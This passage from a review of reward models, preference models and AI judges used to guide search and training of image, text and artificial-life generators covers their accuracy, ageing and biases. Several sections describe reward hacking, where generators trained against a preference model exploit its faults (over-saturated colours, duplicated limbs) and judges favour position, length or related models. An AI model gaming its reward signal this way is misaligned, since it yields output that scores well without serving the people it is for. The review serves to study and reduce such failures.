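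Even small changes to the answers can lower a reward model's accuracy. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites an experiment in which a reward model ranked 72.3% of familiar pairs correctly. Translating the prompts into other languages reduced this to 70.3%, and replacing some words in the answers with random ones reduced it to 65.7%. Since guessing would get 50% right, the random words removed about 30% of the reward model's advantage over chance.

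*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares two ways of getting a score from a language model. An explicit reward model adds a final layer that turns the model's internal description of an answer into a number. An implicit one uses the language model's own probabilities, and scores an answer highly if training on human preferences has made it more likely. The study tested six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on answers that another model had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. The implicit reward models relied more on exact wording than the explicit ones did, and often did worse when it changed.

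The survey also reports that reward models' scores vary much more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. In the earlier example, where 1% of candidates were unfamiliar, a difference of this kind let the unfamiliar candidates win most of the largest searches.

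## Text-to-image generators searched with preference models

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Many generators are diffusion models, which start with an image of random noise and remove the noise in a few dozen steps. Each starting noise leads to a different picture, and some are much better than others. To find the good ones, researchers use preference models, which are reward models for images. These learn from hundreds of thousands of choices by many people, whereas a model of one artist's taste has only one or two thousand scores to learn from.

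### Learning from choices between pictures

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, had annotators rank between four and nine pictures made from the same prompt. The rankings for 8,878 prompts gave 136,892 pairwise comparisons, which the researchers used to train a network that had already learned to relate images to text. It overfitted quickly, so they froze some of its layers. Accuracy on held-out comparisons rose only from 63.1% to 65.1% when they trained on comparisons from about 8,000 prompts instead of 1,000.

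*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected choices from people who wanted the pictures for themselves. Its website shows users two pictures made from their own prompt. The user picks one or calls a tie, the site replaces the rejected picture with a new one, and this continues until the user changes the prompt. The resulting model, PickScore, learned from 583,747 choices by 4,375 users.

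The images in both datasets came mostly from Stable Diffusion, one family of generators. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) used nine generators of several types and added photographs. Contractors made 798,090 choices, and the resulting model is called HPS v2.

| Preference model | Choices in the dataset | Accuracy on held-out choices | Human accuracy or agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
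| ImageReward | 137,000 | 65.1% | 65.3% (two annotators) |
| PickScore | 585,000 | 70.5% | 68.0% (others guessing the user's choice) |
| HPS v2 | 798,000 | 83.3% | 78.1% (two annotators) |

All three models predict a choice about as well as another person would, or better. A model can do better than an individual because it learns the average taste of many people. Wu and colleagues found that one person's choices agreed with the average ranking 85.0% of the time, slightly more often than HPS v2 agreed with people. PickScore's 2.5-point lead over humans is less certain. The humans were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the user had in mind, and with only 500 test choices, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

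The higher accuracy of HPS v2 partly reflects easier comparisons. In its test data, people agreed 93% of the time when one picture came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from GLIDE, a much weaker generator. They agreed only 65% of the time when the pictures came from versions 1.4 and 2.0 of Stable Diffusion. On the ImageReward test set, where every picture comes from Stable Diffusion, HPS v2 was 65.7% accurate. A search usually compares pictures that one generator has made from one prompt, so this lower accuracy is a better guide to how well a preference model can rank them.

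### Trying many starting noises

In the simplest search, best-of-n, the generator makes pictures from many starting noises and the program keeps the one with the highest score. Kirstain and colleagues tested a version that also added phrases such as "award-winning" to the prompt, and kept the picture with the highest PickScore. People chose that picture over the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time, although the added phrases may account for some of that. They chose it over pictures that an aesthetics predictor selected 85.1% of the time.

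Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, studied what happens to other scores when a search raises one of them. They used FLUX.1-dev, a leading generator at the time, and 200 varied prompts. The budget for each search was enough for 96 pictures per prompt. They selected pictures in four ways:

- Aesthetic Score Predictor: predicts how people would rate a picture's visual quality, without using the prompt.
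- CLIPScore: measures how well the picture matches the prompt.
- ImageReward: predicts people's overall preference, given the prompt.
- Combination: ranks the 96 pictures separately by each of these scores and keeps the one with the best average rank.

Ranks are useful here because the three scores have very different scales. Suppose one picture comes first for aesthetics but 60th and 70th on the other two scores, while another comes tenth on all three. Their average ranks are about 44 and 10, so the second picture wins.

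The researchers measured every result with all three scores and had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose AI model, grade the pictures from 0 to 100.

| Pictures selected by | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward score | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic Score Predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
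| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| Combination | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

Selecting for aesthetics made the pictures match their prompts slightly less well, and selecting for CLIPScore slightly lowered their aesthetic score. Ma, Tong and colleagues use the term "verifier hacking" for this overfitting to a scoring model's biases. Selecting by ImageReward raised all three scores, probably because its training data covered both appearance and fit with the prompt. Selecting by a combination of the three scores achieved 72% of the largest gain in ImageReward, about half of the largest gains in the other two, and the best grade from Gemini.

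However, a combination can do worse when one of its scores does not suit the task. The researchers repeated the test with prompts that specify colours, shapes, textures and positions, and used other vision models to check whether the pictures matched. ImageReward alone did better than the combination in all six categories. The aesthetic score made up a third of the combination, and selecting by it produced less accurate textures than no search.

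The side effects on the other scores were small because the search left the generator unchanged and could only select pictures that the generator already produced. Human judgements are missing where they matter most because the study used Gemini in place of people, and Gemini's judgements may resemble those of one of the scoring models.

Scores for single pictures also don't measure how varied a set of pictures is. In an earlier experiment, Ma, Tong and colleagues had a simpler generator make pictures of given categories and kept those that a classifier recognised most confidently. The pictures became more recognisable but less varied. Changing the noise only slightly at each step of the search reduced this loss of variety, but with FLUX.1-dev it gave smaller gains than trying unrelated noises.

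A second scoring model is a useful check only if it is reliable itself. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of filling in missing parts of pictures, used various reward models to select good and bad examples for training generators, then scored the trained generators with the same models. A reliable model should score a generator trained on its own selections highly, but the researchers found that some models were not reliable evaluators.

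### Adjusting the generator's weights

Making 96 pictures to get one good one takes a lot of computation. The alternative is to adjust the generator's weights so that it usually produces high-scoring pictures. Xu and colleagues did this by calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the ImageReward score. In a 40-step generation process, the scores of unfinished pictures were all low up to about step 15 and became a good guide to the final result only after step 30. Training therefore stops the process at a random step from 30 onwards, estimates the finished picture, and adjusts the weights to raise its score. They also kept training the generator on its original task to slow down overfitting.

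Reinforcement learning does not need this calculation because it uses only the scores of finished pictures. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) used it to train Janus-Pro, a generator that builds pictures piece by piece instead of from noise. When the reward was a version of the Human Preference Score (HPS), the HPS and aesthetic scores rose, but measures of whether the picture contained the right objects fell. After about 1,200 training steps, the scores began to collapse.

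The trained generator's pictures had over-saturated colours. Hong and colleagues also describe misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. They added a second reward from an object detector, which can confirm that a requested racket is present without checking whether its frame is bent. Training became more stable, but the pictures still looked unrealistic.

The human evaluation in this study tested the scoring models rather than the trained generators. The researchers used human judgement to assemble 202 pairs of pictures, each with one sound picture and one with visible faults. HPS scored the sound picture higher in 108 pairs, or 53%, which is no better than chance, so training on HPS puts almost no pressure on the generator to avoid such faults. The Aesthetic Score Predictor scored the sound picture higher in only 42% of pairs, so it tended to favour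 the faulty ones. ImageReward did best among the existing models, with 68%.

As a remedy, Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward, an AI model that looks for faults, by having a program refine its written instructions using about 200 example pictures. It picked the picture without faults 80% of the time. Adding it to HPS raised the realism score on an automatic benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. The original generator's realism score was 0.36, so by this measure training on HPS alone had already made the pictures more realistic. That is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description. Asking people to compare pictures from before and after training would help settle this.

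Other preference models have different biases. According to *RealGen* (2025), HPS v2 gives higher scores to reddish pictures and PickScore to purple ones, while real photographs do not always score well. The paper's method replaces human preferences with programs that detect AI-generated images, and rewards pictures that these detectors rate as less artificial. This addresses realism, but a realistic photograph can still be badly composed.

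Adjusting the generator's weights can also reduce variety. *HPSv3++* (2026) reports that pictures made from the same prompt become more alike as reinforcement learning continues. The preference model must then compare pictures that are more alike than most pairs in its training data. In one example, the standard deviation of its scores fell from 1.07 to 0.82 during this training.

### How preference models age

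The pictures change even without a search, because people keep building new generators. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) collected 1.17 million comparisons that included high-quality photographs and pictures from newer generators. Most pairs had 9 to 19 judges each. The next table compares accuracy on this dataset and on the 2023 dataset behind HPS v2.

| Preference model | 2023 test pictures | 2025 test pictures | Change in points |
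|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 74.0% | 58.6% | −15.4 |
| PickScore | 79.8% | 65.6% | −14.2 |
| HPS v2 | 83.3% | 65.3% | −18.0 |
| HPSv3 | 85.4% | 76.9% | −8.5 |

Some of this decline is probably due to a harder test. HPSv3 lost 8.5 points even though its training data included pictures like those in the 2025 set. If the newer test is harder by that amount for every model, the models' age explains about half of the drop for HPS v2 and less than half for PickScore.

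*HPSv3++* then tested HPSv3 on pictures from Qwen-Image, a generator missing from HPSv3's training data. Annotators compared pictures made from the same prompt, once for appearance and once for how well they followed the prompt. HPSv3 agreed with the annotators about 75% of the time on appearance and 73% on following the prompt, which suggests that its accuracy had hardly declined on this newer generator.

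However, these figures are too high because of how the researchers cleaned their data. They discarded a comparison if two automatic judges both disagreed with the human choice, and one of the judges was HPSv3, so it had disagreed with the annotator on every discarded pair. This reduced the appearance comparisons from 164,000 to 117,000 and the text comparisons from 145,000 to 95,000. If the discarded pairs count as errors and the test set is typical of the rest, HPSv3 agreed with the original choices only about 53% of the time on appearance and 48% on text. Some of the discarded choices were surely human slips, so its true accuracy lies between these figures and the reported ones. The pairs were also difficult because both pictures came from the same generator, but a search has to compare exactly such pairs.

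### Newer preference models tested with people

Two recent preference models have done well in tests with people, one at selecting pictures and the other at training a generator. Ma, Shui and colleagues used HPSv3 in a search with two stages:

1. Four generators each make pictures from the prompt, and the one with the highest average score goes on to the second stage.
2. That generator makes a batch of pictures. The program blends the best one with fresh noise, uses it as the starting point for the next batch, and repeats this for several rounds.

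They ran the same search with older preference models and asked people to compare the results on 100 prompts. People preferred the pictures found with HPSv3 to those found with ImageReward in 87% of comparisons, and also preferred them to those found with PickScore and HPS v2. The pictures found with PickScore had colours that were too strong. These comparisons show that HPSv3 guides this search better than the older models, but they do not include pictures made without any search.

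HPSv3++ trains HPSv3 further on the cleaned comparisons of Qwen-Image pictures, removing the part of each update that would conflict with what the model learned from older pictures. A second stage adds unlabelled pictures from several generators and from different points in reinforcement learning. In that stage, the preference model also takes as input how far the generator's training has progressed, and learns to spread its scores more widely.

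Accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose during the second stage, from 75% to 79% for appearance and from 80% to 88% for following the text. The wider spread alone would not show that the ranking had improved.

The human test compared two versions of Qwen-Image, trained by reinforcement learning with the same settings but different preference models. Twelve people compared the results on 100 prompts and chose the picture from the HPSv3++ version 77.5% of the time. This is good evidence that new labels help when they are collected on pictures from the generator about to be trained. But the test did not include the original Qwen-Image, which might have done better than either version. It also does not show how HPSv3++ would perform on a generator released later.

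Collecting votes continuously is one way to keep a preference model up to date with new generators. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a preference model trained on about 5 million votes from a public leaderboard, covering more than 100 generators between April 2025 and June 2026. The researchers randomly altered the training pictures' brightness, contrast and saturation, which should make it harder for a generator to gain points through colour alone. During reinforcement learning, they combined the model's score with checks for missing or unwanted content and with a penalty for exploits they had already observed.

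*DiT-Reward* (2026) builds a preference model from the internal representations of an image generator instead of a separate image-recognition network. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) points out that a search can also supply useful training examples, because the pictures it finds can reveal a scoring model's weaknesses. People would still have to label those pictures to show which high scores are wrong.

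## General-purpose AI judges in place of the human rater

Preference models need fresh human choices as image generators change. Some researchers have tried to do without human ratings for the task by showing candidates to a large language model, or to a vision-language model that also accepts images, with a written prompt such as "Which of these two moves more adorably?" The model's answer determines which candidates the search keeps.

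Using a general-purpose AI model as the judge removes or weakens several causes of failure. Unlike GP-Music's network, which learned from 100 ratings, a general-purpose model has learned from vast amounts of text and images, so fewer candidates are completely unlike its training data. It can judge the finished picture or text instead of the genes, and it does not get tired or impatient. However, its judgements may differ from those of the person who wants the results, and the search still favours candidates that the model overrates.

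### Creatures bred to move "adorably"

Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation*, used a vision-language model to breed simulated soft-bodied creatures. Each creature consists of square blocks on a seven-by-seven grid. Each block is rigid, soft, or an actuator that stretches and shrinks horizontally or vertically in a regular cycle. The creature's code lists the type of block in each position and the point in the cycle at which each actuator starts, so body shape and movement evolve together.

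The judge was a compressed version of Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, small enough to run on one graphics card.

1. The program draws two creatures at random from a population of 30.
2. It takes four snapshots of each creature's movement and places the two rows of snapshots one above the other in a single image.
3. The model describes the shapes and how they change, defines the evaluation term, names its main criterion in one word and picks the top or bottom row.
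4. The program swaps the rows and asks again. It accepts the choice only if the model picks the same creature both times.
5. The winner becomes a parent. The process repeats until there are 30 parents for the next generation.

A run of 50 generations therefore needs about 3,000 judgements or more. The researchers did five runs for each of five terms: adorably, weirdly, solemnly, dynamically and motionlessly. By the end, two creatures from the same population differed in fewer than 20 positions of their code on average, compared with 33.9 when parents were chosen at random. The model must have consistently favoured certain features, though not necessarily the right ones. The same model also preferred creatures from the last generation to those from the first for all five terms, but this check cannot reveal a mistake the model made throughout the run.

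For "adorably", three runs produced walkers with leg-like parts and two produced bouncing blobs. "Weirdly" and "dynamically" both led to bodies with slits that opened and closed, while "solemnly" and "motionlessly" both led to nearly square bodies. The model's one-word criteria overlapped in the same way, so it apparently treated "solemn" as close in meaning to "still".

Although the model was told that a creature always stays in one piece, its most common criterion for "weirdly" was "disjunction". The slits may have done well because they made a body look as if it were splitting apart in the snapshots.

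### The same search with people choosing

In a separate experiment, nine students made the selections for "adorably", "weirdly" and "solemnly", with three students per term. Each completed one run of 20 generations, or 600 choices. They started with the same creatures and pairs the model had judged, so their first-generation choices could be compared directly with the model's.

| Term | Same choice as the model | Creatures people bred | Creatures the model bred |
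|---|---|---|---|
| Adorably | 43% | Animal-like shapes and movements | Walkers with leg-like parts, or bouncing blobs |
| Weirdly | 62% | Bodies that spread wide | Bodies with slits that open and close |
| Solemnly | 56% | Dense, nearly square bodies that barely move | Nearly square bodies, often hollow |

Overall, the students and the model agreed on 145 of 270 pairs, or 54%, where chance would give 50%. Agreement was highest for "weirdly", but even there one of the three students agreed with the model only 43% of the time.

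The final creatures were more alike than one would expect from these figures. A weak shared preference, such as one for large movements, can have this effect by adding up over hundreds of choices. However, the researchers compared the creatures mostly by eye, and they based their map of the creatures' similarity on descriptions written by the same Gemma model that had acted as judge.

Miyazaki and colleagues call the human experiment an auxiliary comparison and do not treat the students' choices as correct answers. Each run had only one person, so the researchers cannot tell whether the model disagrees with people in general, people disagree with each other, or individuals are inconsistent. The students also judged Japanese words, with a definition on the screen, while the model judged English words and defined them itself.

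The experiment shows that a model and people can breed similar shapes, but nobody asked the students whether they found the model's creatures adorable. The researchers could test this by showing people unlabelled pairs of one creature from the first generation of a model-guided run and one from the last.

The students generally found the task interesting, but most felt burdened by the repeated choices. They tended to become more tired and less focused. This supports automating the choices, but it also means that the students' later choices may have been less careful. "Solemnly" was harder to judge than "adorably".

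### Evolved texts and their AI scores

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) used an earlier method to evolve short texts, and human ratings of the results are available. Quality-diversity search looks for a varied collection of good candidates instead of a single best one. It divides the possibilities into bins, such as 20 steps from a very negative opinion to a very positive one, and keeps the best candidate found for each bin.

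One language model wrote new texts in the style of earlier ones. Another judged whether each text was a good one on the topic and whether it was, for example, positive or negative. The probability of a "yes" to the first question gave the quality score, and the answer to the second determined the text's bin. The topics were opinions on eating vegetables and stories about a spy and a politician.

Evolution produced collections with much better AI scores than repeatedly sampling texts with the same three hand-written examples. The researchers and some colleagues then rated a selection of texts from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them. They gave the evolved texts 3.9 on average and the sampled ones 4.1. A combined human measure of quality and variety was almost equal, at 0.772 for evolution and 0.767 for sampling. Each figure covers only 15 texts, so either method could be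 better, but the human ratings did not show the clear advantage for evolution that the AI scores did.

Across the study's 280 human ratings, people generally gave higher ratings to texts with higher AI scores. Among texts with AI scores between 0.995 and 1, however, the scores and ratings were unrelated. Bradley and colleagues suspect that some texts contained features or phrases that raised the AI score without improving the text.

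Runs that started with hand-written examples produced texts with an average human rating of 3.9, while runs that started with the language model's own texts averaged 2.2. The AI judge's scores did not clearly differ between the two sets of runs. The examples must have helped keep the search among texts that people liked, which the judge could not do alone.

A language model was still a better judge than a simpler measure. Another version scored each text by how closely its numerical summary matched that of a short description. The highest-scoring opinions ended up very similar to the description, and people rated them lower than the texts the language model selected in all four comparisons.

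### Learning what counts as different

The designer of such a search has to name the kinds of variety in advance. When Bradley and colleagues sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, the interaction between the two characters was underdeveloped in many stories. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, instead learn a measure of variety from human similarity judgements, such as which of two pictures is more like a third. These judgements can reflect differences that the designer has not thought of.

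This worked better than deriving variety from the data without human input, and about as well as measures designed by hand. It also made the output of a text-to-image generator more varied. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) reports similar benefits on standard test problems.

These human judgements measure only how candidates differ, so the search still needs a quality score, and a candidate that exploits that score can be kept as the best in its bin. In Bradley and colleagues' method, an AI judge rates both quality and variety, while in Ding and colleagues' method, people provide the judgements of variety.

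### How well judges select

An AI judge's scores for a set of answers can agree fairly well with reference scores while the judge is still poor at picking the best one. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 rate four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated at 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores. But picking the answer GPT-5 rated highest gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect selector would have given.

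Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, because some prompts had low scores for all their answers. Agreement about these prompts raises the overall correlation but does not help to choose between answers to the same prompt, where the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the pairs were tied. If four answers have true scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge scores them all the same, picking one at random gives 0.74 on average.

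When GPT-5 compared two answers directly, it recovered much of the lost information. In one test, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. Some of the pairs in that test included a deliberately bad answer, which made the task easier. The benefit was less consistent in stricter best-of-4 tests.

*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) tested judges in a search with many rounds. Each task had 20 candidate prompts of known accuracy, and in every round the judge compared the answers that two prompts had produced. A perfect judge led the search to the best prompt by the fourth round. With one language model as judge, the search ended up with prompts ranked second or third on two tasks. On a third task, where that judge kept making the same mistakes, the chosen prompt stayed between sixth and eighth. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did much better as the judge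 on the third task and was nearly perfect on the other two.

Another way to make judgements more reliable is to split the instruction into requirements. In *Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns the instruction into yes-or-no checks, such as whether a chart has a title. The judge answers each check and explains what needs fixing. On a software benchmark, the method met 61.9% of requirements, compared with 39.9% for the best rival system.

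The search used only four candidates at a time and three rounds of evolution, so it provides little evidence about heavy selection. The same judge also scored the final results on two of the four benchmarks. A quality like "adorable" would be harder to split into checks than the parts of a chart.

### Picbreeder without people

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) recreated Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures, published their favourites and continued from each other's work. Vision-language models, mostly Gemini 2.5 Pro, replaced the users and had no particular target. The models published 2,000 pictures in each run.

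The models kept returning to a few images, so many of these pictures were near copies, with dozens of small variations on the same fox or fishbone. On a measure of visual variety, the models' collections scored 0.614, about the same as random selection (0.612) and below the human collection (0.681). Replacing a quarter of the models' selection steps with random ones increased variety and kept about as many recognisable objects, but made the pictures less refined.

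The researchers also gave the model up to 1,000 different personalities, such as one that searched for the red of terracotta clay. With 1,000, variety of meaning rose to 0.734, slightly above the human collection's 0.730. This measure compared captions written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. But 10% to 20% of the pictures were now uninterpretable patterns, mostly in grey, which could count as varied if their captions differed. The researchers liken these patterns to images designed to fool a neural network.

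Earle and colleagues got worse results with a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, which concentrated more on perfecting a few forms. They judged the pictures' quality themselves and suggest testing that judgement with user studies.

In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025) had a model propose new written targets as patterns evolved in a simulation. One version produced more visual novelty, and another produced more coherent sequences. Changing targets also gives a search less time to exploit the judge's weaknesses on any one target.

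### Biases of order, length and origin

AI judges often change their choice when the two candidates swap places. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of twelve judges, only 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same. The judges chose the first position in both orders for 15.0% of pairs, and the second in both orders for 4.2%. But some judges favour the second position. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position in both orders for 794 pairs of summaries, and the first in both orders for one pair.

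The size of the bias also varies between judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first position's share of wins was from 50% for 21 judges. The difference ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the much smaller Qwen 3 8B. Long texts can be particularly difficult to judge. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini gave contradictory verdicts on 78.7% of pairs in one dataset when the order of the texts was swapped.

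This bias is fairly easy to handle in a search. If the program randomises the order of the candidates, the bias adds noise but does not favour any type of candidate, because offspring do not inherit a position on the screen. The swap check that Miyazaki and colleagues used removes most of the remaining effect, but it requires twice as many judgements.

A bias towards length is more dangerous because later candidates can inherit the length of earlier ones. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people judging the same pairs. Longer answers also differ in content, so length may not explain the whole gap.

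Swapping the order of the answers does not correct a judge's length bias. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a correction for length and format raised agreement with the reference judgements from 58% to 86% on pairs where these features misled the judge, but hardly changed it on ordinary pairs. The researchers fitted the correction using reference judgements, so a designer would again need some trustworthy ratings.

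Judges also tend to favour answers from related models. *PRIMEAPE* found this in nine of twelve combinations of judge and generator, with an advantage of 5 to 11 percentage points. This could affect a search in which one model both writes and judges, as GPT-4 did when Bradley and colleagues evolved poems. GPT-4's ratings of the same poem varied by no more than one point out of ten, but this consistency does not rule out bias.

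### Fitting the judge to one person

A written instruction conveys only what a person can put into words. The word "adorably" led to walkers in some runs and blobs in others, so a user who wanted only one of these would have needed a more precise instruction. Many people cannot explain their taste that well, which is why interactive evolution lets them choose instead.

Interviewing a person can help an AI judge predict their taste. The system in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* predicted people's image ratings better than other people did. The paper suggests that it may even predict a person's taste at a given time better than the same person could later. That is encouraging, but in a search the system would also have to work on images that the person has never seen or discussed.

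Other methods add a few human ratings. *Undertone* (2026) adjusts a vision-language model's judgements to one person, using up to 100 of that person's ratings in its tests. It starts with the tastes of many earlier raters, which helps when ratings are scarce but pulls predictions towards the majority. People whose taste is unlike any earlier rater's benefit least. *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (2026) found that the models' internal features contain useful information about individual taste, but the researchers have yet to make the models use it in their written judgements.

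A designer can also use human ratings to improve the judge's instruction. *SPLICE* (2026) searches for wording that brings a judge's scores closer to human ratings. Its best version reached an average rank correlation of 0.74, and improving the wording gradually generally helped. However, best-of-n selection among new versions produced instructions that made the judge's scores match human ratings less well than the original hand-written instruction did.

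## What the cases share, and which design choices helped

Searches have gone wrong with rating models trained on 100 human scores and with models trained on more than 250,000 rated photographs. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Human labels | Candidates the model judged | Held-out result | Who judged the results | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biles and colleagues: GenJam | Keystrokes for good or bad; number not reported in the abstract | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Failed, according to the authors |
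| Johanson and Poli: GP-Music | 200 scores, 100 of them for training | Up to 25,000 per run | Average error of 7.16 on a scale from 1 to 100 | The researchers | Pleasant tunes, but less nice than those bred by hand |
| Baluja and colleagues: images from pixels | Users' selections; number not reported in the abstract | Not reported | Error of 0.20, against 0.24 for random guessing | Not reported | The networks barely generalised |
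| Machado and colleagues: NEvAr | None, only labels of origin | 2,500 images in each of 11 rounds | 0.5% to 0.8% misclassified | Nobody rated their appeal | Every round produced images misclassified as paintings |
| Wang and colleagues: fashion images | 100 ratings per search | 200 per generation | Not reported | Six other people | Probably more satisfactory images |
| Hornby and Bongard: line drawings | None, only simulated choices | Up to 1,875 between choices | Not reported | A formula | Far more nearly perfect squares |
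| Brandizzi and colleagues: Minecraft | 29 generations of up to 24 structures | 71 generations | Above 80% accuracy | The researchers | Said to match the user's preferences |
| Christiano and colleagues: Atari | 5,500 comparisons per game | 50 million steps of play | Not reported | The game score | Good play in most games |
| Stiennon and colleagues: summaries | About 65,000 comparisons in the full dataset | Not reported | Not reported for the early version tested | People | Better at first, then worse |
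| Gao and colleagues: written answers | None, only labels from a gold model | Up to 60,000 per question | Near chance with under 2,000 comparisons | The gold model | Better at first, then worse |
| Hall and Yaman: abstract pictures | Ratings of over 250,000 photographs | About 18,000 scores per run | Not reported for these pictures | 31 new people | No better than random pictures |
| *HPSv3++*: generated pictures | 212,000 comparisons after cleaning | Not reported | 79% for appearance, 88% for following the text | 12 people | Better than with the older model |
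| Miyazaki and colleagues: moving creatures | None for the model's own runs | About 3,000 judgements or more per run | 54% agreement with students | Nobody rated their appeal | Shapes partly like those people bred |

Only four of the thirteen outcomes come from tests where a group of people judged the results: those for fashion images, summaries, abstract pictures and *HPSv3++*.

Several of the held-out results are also too favourable. GP-Music's test set probably contained copies of tunes from the training set. Machado and colleagues deliberately left duplicates in their data so that images which had become common in one round would count for more in the next training, and they acknowledge that their training and test sets overlap as a result. They also expect that the first-round networks would do badly on the held-out images from the twelfth round. *HPSv3++* discarded some of the comparisons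 on which its older model had disagreed with people.

### Which causes fit which failures

A shortage of ratings best explains the oldest failures. GP-Music's network learned from 100 scores, and one GenJam population supplies at most 112 rated measures and phrases. But a shortage cannot explain every failure, because NIMA and the reward model for summaries had far more labels and still failed when a search relied on them.

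Researchers can identify poor inputs most easily by changing the input and keeping the labels. McCormack and Lomas did this with one artist's images, and the network that received growth numbers did much worse than the one that received pictures. GenJam may have failed for a similar reason, if its network did not receive the chords and neighbouring phrases that mentors heard. *Using Recurrent Neural Networks to Judge Fitness in Musical Genetic Algorithms* (2017) tested recurrent networks, which read notes in order and retain information about earlier ones, in a program based on GenJam. It compared them with human feedback and concluded that they can effectively take the listener's place but still have many weaknesses, so more context within the melody was not a complete solution.

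Several researchers describe drifting ratings, but none traces a particular failure to drift. Machado and colleagues say that tired users rate less consistently and grow bored with one type of image, so novelty can come to matter more than beauty. To measure drift, researchers would have to show people the same candidates early and late in a session. When Lomas categorised his images a second time, he put 97% of them in the same category, which suggests that his categories were stable, but scores may drift more than categories.

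The evidence for missing bad examples is better, because the problem also appeared where labels were plentiful or free of mistakes. NEvAr's first classifier had thousands of correctly labelled images but few evolved ones of intermediate complexity. The Pong agents had an error-free simulated rater, but the early clips probably showed very few winning shots, so good examples can be missing too. Spector and Alpern (1995) trained a network on existing music, and the melodies it scored highly did not appeal to them. *Fitness in Evolutionary Art and Music* (Johnson, 2016) describes a search for images that a face detector would accept. Many of the results looked nothing like faces and were accepted because of faults in the detector.

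Search pressure is the cause that researchers have isolated most clearly. Stiennon and colleagues kept the reward model fixed and changed only how far they optimised the language model against it. But a harder search does damage only if the reward model has faults to exploit, so search pressure is not an independent cause.

In other cases, several causes explain the failure equally well. GP-Music had few ratings and its search reached unfamiliar tunes, while Hall and Yaman used unsuitable training data and an intensive search.

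A short listening test could have narrowed down the causes in GP-Music. The original listener would rate three groups of 20 tunes without knowing where they came from:

- Random tunes from a new starting population. Large errors here would mean that the network had not learned the listener's taste well, because of too few ratings, unreliable ratings or poor inputs.
- Random tunes from the last generation of an unattended run. If large errors appeared only from this group onwards, the search had moved too far from the training data.
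- The tunes that the network scored highest in that run. If the network overrated only these, the selection effect would be the main problem.

At ten seconds per tune, the whole test would take ten minutes.

### Ranking the design choices

The next table ranks nine design choices by the strength of the evidence that they improve the results of a search. Tests in which people judged the results count most, followed by tests with a known true score and then by tests in which a larger model replaced the human judges. A dash means that the main studies did not include that kind of test.

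| Rank | Design choice | People | Known true score | Model playing the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limits on search | Summaries got worse under heavy optimisation | Mixed results in school mathematics | Gold score peaked and then fell |
| 2 | Fresh ratings during the search | New labels gave better pictures | Agents played poorly when all comparisons came first | – |
| 3 | Mixed evaluation | Fewer ratings needed to find a dress | Many more nearly perfect squares | – |
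| 4 | More ratings | Slightly better predictions | – | Steady but shrinking gains |
| 5 | Ensembles | – | Better new agents in a two-room world | Much less overoptimisation |
| 6 | Better inputs | Much better predictions | – | – |
| 7 | Comparisons in place of scores | Worse predictions in GP-Music | Better for robots, no clear difference in Atari | – |
| 8 | General-purpose judges | No clear gain for evolved texts | Chosen prompts ranged from the best to eighth of 20 | – |
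| 9 | Common rating scale | No test of the scale by itself | Faster on seven functions | – |

A low rank does not mean that a choice is bad. Better inputs rank sixth because researchers mostly tested them on held-out ratings rather than in a search.

### Limits on search, fresh ratings and mixed evaluation

The evidence for limiting search is strong, but it does not show where to set the limit. In the broad test by Gui and colleagues, for example, stopping at four answers instead of 32 would usually have lost some quality.

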